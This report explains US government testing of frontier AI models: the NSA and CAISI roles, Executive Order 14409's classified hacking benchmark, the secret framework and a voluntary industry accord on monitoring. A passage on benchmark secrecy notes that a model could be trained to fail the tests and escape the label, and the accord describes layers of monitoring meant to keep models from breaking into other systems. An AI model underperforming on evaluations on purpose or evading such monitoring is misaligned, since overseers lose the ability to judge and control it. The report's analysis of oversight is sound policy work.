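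*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that AI companies and the administration had been discussing this danger in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and finish it.

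The public learned of the matter on December 2, in two announcements that differed in tone. In one, a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies that had found the weaknesses helped the agencies reach this assessment.

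The NSA's separate notice was more urgent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The agency told those who own, run or supply National Security Systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers.

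The two messages are compatible. As the NSA pointed out, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. An attack that nobody can yet carry out is therefore a much greater concern for the owner of a military plan, which may still be secret in ten years, than for someone buying shoes online.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve for these systems. The guidance did not say that anyone had broken them. For equipment that can't yet switch, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, was blunter, advising people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, another common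 method. "Yes, we were briefed on something," Prince wrote, so the government or the labs had evidently told at least one company besides the AI developers. Cloudflare, Apple, Microsoft and five other companies, including the three AI developers, also jointly urged organizations to switch as soon as possible.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. This is useful support from a second government, although the British agency's information came from the Americans. The agency kept its timetable,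 under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030.

On November 30, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack against lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Whitehouse clarified that the new discovery concerned other algorithms, which are already in use. If the warning had been about the lattice research, the government would have been telling people to move toward the weaker system.

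On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The companies then consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also moved up the conversion of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

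### The request to pause research

The companies' statement does not mention a pause, but VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the labs to stop this work and that it was unclear whether all of them had. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Both said Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic paused in October. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement.

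These accounts attribute the request to the NSA or the administration, and none mentions the AI Security Center. The center might have been involved, since protecting the labs' findings from Chinese spies would fit its mission. But the weaknesses were in cryptography, and the NSA had cryptography experts long before it had an AI center, so the request could easily have come from another part of the agency.

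The NSA was also considering lasting restrictions, according to Reuters' sources. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would face limits on using AI to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. The agency had shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

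A first look would help the NSA warn the operators of vulnerable systems before criminals or foreign spies learned of a flaw. It could also help the agency's own codebreakers, who might prefer that the flaw stay unfixed. Reuters did not report how the NSA would choose between warning operators and leaving a flaw unfixed, or whether a company could publish a finding if the agency objected.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and who sees the results. The labs' joint statement was less accommodating, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the work Americans could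 not.

The strength of that objection depends on how far ahead the American labs are. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, a long pause could use up most of the time that defenders have to replace vulnerable encryption before others find the same flaws. A short pause might still be worthwhile if it kept the labs from producing a working attack that a spy could steal.

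Security clearances would also be a problem, because American AI companies employ many foreign experts. The companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for American staff. One source said the government could even classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

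## Testing AI models with the AI Safety Institute and its successor

In 2026, AI companies reported their cryptography findings to both the NSA and CAISI, which had shared the government's testing of AI models since late 2024. At first CAISI, the civilian agency, led the testing and the NSA had one classified specialty. Since June 2026, the NSA's director has had the authority to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need special handling.

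### The division of labor in 2024

AISI began by signing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these gave NIST, AISI's parent, access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements did not provide for publishing test results, and they did not cover other developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

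President Biden set out AISI's role in National Security Memorandum 25 of October 24, 2024, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* reproduces. AISI became the government's main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. It was to lead unclassified tests for dangers such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. Within 180 days, it was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. Biden assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department.

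The memorandum gave the NSA, acting through the center, 120 days to develop quick, systematic classified tests of how far AI models could detect, create or worsen offensive cyber threats. AISI and the center could therefore test the same model for the same danger using different material. For example, AISI might ask the model to break into a practice network built from public software, while the center might test it with a technique that the NSA had caught a foreign service using and could not show to the model's developer. The memorandum alone is not evidence that the center built these tests.

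A month later AISI brought government specialists together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The other members came from the Defense Department, represented by the CDAO and the NSA; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises.

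AISI needed these partners because judging a model's answers often takes knowledge that AISI lacked. If a model describes how to make a nerve agent, for example, someone has to know whether the recipe would work. AISI listed the NSA as a member of TRAINS but didn't mention the center, so the center's role is unclear.

### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" from the name and presenting the change as a turn away from regulation. CAISI continued much of AISI's work, including serving as industry's main contact, making voluntary agreements and leading unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical dangers. It also took on the study of foreign AI, and that September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

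More large technology companies agreed to share their models in May 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had by then renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match CAISI's directives. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before deployment, including some models that were still unreleased. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, officials were not blocking releases at that point, but their reviews could influence how and when a model came out.

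Other agencies also wanted to evaluate AI models. In April, Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI had access to the model but CISA did not. By May, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post story cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). Plans for an executive order suggested that the administration preferred the spy agencies for the job.

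The order came on June 2. Three days later NSPM-11, the memorandum on partnerships with AI companies, rescinded Biden's memorandum. The AI Security Center seems to have lost its clearest public assignment to test models for hacking ability. Its statutory duties concern guidance and promoting secure practices, although the law lets the director add others. The change probably mattered less to CAISI, which still had its agreements with companies and its instructions from Lutnick.

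*The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the June order. Even if it paused the reports, CAISI may have kept testing models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the models and how much the public learns. Senator Ted Budd wrote about the reports in his *CAISI Letter* (2026).

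CAISI was renamed a second time in 2026, very probably because of the same September order that explains the NSA center's new name. There is no sign that CAISI's duties changed.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

An earlier draft of the June order asked for 90 days of early access to new models. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks for up to 30 days.

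The process starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of a model's hacking abilities. A simple, hypothetical version might give every model the same 100 programs with known flaws and count how many it can break into without help. The agencies also have to set a threshold. If it were 60 programs, a model that broke into 75 could become a "covered frontier model".

The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would qualify. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

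If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though news stories often describe it as 30 days before release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on April 1 so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems. The government could have it from March 2, even if the public doesn't get it until June or never gets it.

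In the last step, the developer and the government choose the partners together. The order is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already tried something similar by sharing a preview of Mythos with 150 organizations and experts in cyber defense.

| Step | Who decides | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the voluntary framework | The treasury secretary, the defense secretary through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary through the CISA director | The White House chief of staff through the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary through the NIST director |
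| Determine that a model is covered | The NSA director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, the CISA director and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials |
| Give the government early access | The developer | Nobody |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Nobody named |

NIST therefore advises on the design of the system, but it is not among the agencies, such as CISA, that the NSA director must consult about covered status. The order does not mention CAISI.

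It does not mention the center either. The director could give the testing to the center, a natural choice after the 2024 memorandum, or to another part of the NSA. NSPM-11 names the center for partnerships to secure advanced AI, but not for deciding which models are covered.

### Disputes over the order

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that only half of the system is voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The NSA applies the label using a classified benchmark that the developer can't see or contest.

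The order partly addresses this concern by stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the label by itself doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. There is also a reasonable case for not giving developers a veto over the label, because a model that can break into hospital networks is dangerous whether or not its developer agrees with the description. But Koopman is right that the label could do harm on its own. A bank might hesitate to buy a product that the NSA had classed as a powerful hacking tool, and the developer would have no public test results to cite in response.

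The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order is a little ambiguous here, because it assigns "such a determination" to the director just after a passage about setting the threshold, which three departments are supposed to do together. Either way, the director has the main say. The federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in research centers it already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. That would add time, but these centers already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts, and the government would keep the final decision.

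David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the cut in the limit from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. The program is voluntary, and a company that expects to lose three months to a competitor may refuse to join. But the shorter limit also weakens testing. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, Rosen and O'Brien support the order overall but include a warning from their colleague Theo Bearman that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies give them. Bearman wants longer access and a role for qualified outside testers.

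The Congressional Research Service says that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. O'Brien says that companies use their most capable models internally first and may never release some of them, so he wants the NSA to test those models as well. The order's early access period depends on a planned release, so it is poorly suited to a model that stays inside the company.

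### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, the White House held staff-level meetings with companies to go over the final version. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

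The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, a distinction Constantin (2026) also drew in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the tests than for the framework. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and escape the label, and foreign intelligence services could learn from the questions which attacks the NSA takes most seriously. The framework is supposed to cover subjects such as confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and the selection of trusted partners, and publishing those rules would give a hacker little help.

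The White House said little publicly to answer that point. An official told Axios that just because something was unclassified didn't mean it should be broadcast to everyone.

Because of the secrecy, companies that were not at the meetings might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, who the trusted partners were or the reasoning behind any result. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, which matters to the Five Eyes allies that sign the NSA's guidance.

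CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished on September 10 despite the complaints. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the White House cyber director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

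The one decision that became public was to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from the program. The White House told developers about it in August. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that on the same day the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. The exclusion leaves an odd gap, because testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company can shut off a closed model that proves dangerous, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

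### Who takes part

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He mentioned many conversations with frontier companies but would not name them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers, or receive one for security testing. Kosiba's remarks did not show that any company had handed over an unreleased model under the framework.

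The NSA also wants models for its own work. *The New York Times*, as cited by Defense One, reported that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA may therefore want to use the same models it checks for dangerous hacking abilities. This gives it expertise that few civilian testers have, but it also gives companies a reason to ask what the NSA will do with a model during its 30 days. The order calls for limits on use and disclosure, which would be in the unpublished framework.

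Which companies are participating remains uncertain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Microsoft took part in the August review and Nvidia staff attended. None of this shows that a company joined. The agreements with CAISI are stronger evidence that companies take part in government testing, but they are separate from the order. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. If it does, CAISI may still be doing much of the unclassified testing while the NSA runs the classified benchmark, though neither agency has published such an arrangement.

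### The September accord and the task force

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
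2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Even supporters reacted differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

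The accord and the June order both concern a model's hacking abilities, but the accord relies on companies, their boards and outside auditors, while the order relies on the NSA. An auditor under the accord might find that a company's monitoring is sound without learning how the company's model did on the classified benchmark. The renaming order that Trump signed the same day does not replace the testing process.

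Within days, Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, or Super Intelligence Task Force, according to The American Bazaar's October 5 report, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Jay Clayton leads it. As director of national intelligence, he also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei, a journalist, plausibly infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" helped Clayton get the job. The June order gives Clayton's office no specific role in deciding which models are covered, so any influence he has on testing probably comes through the task force or his oversight of the NSA.

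### Reports of rejected models

The system may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. On December 6, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or explain what pulling one back involved, which could be anything from delaying a launch to withdrawing the model from certain customers.

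If the report is right, officials must have relied on something other than the June order, which doesn't authorize mandatory preclearance. They may have persuaded the companies, since a developer that wants federal contracts or hopes to avoid a public fight with the White House could find a request hard to refuse. They may also have used other laws. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This may be the export control dispute over Mythos 5 that Defense One describes, in which parts of the NSA temporarily lost access. The administration later lifted those restrictions.

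VandeHei attributes the scrutiny to the NSA and the rejections to the administration, and does not mention the center. He also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that his claim is too broad, though it may hold for tests that require secret knowledge of how states break into each other's networks.
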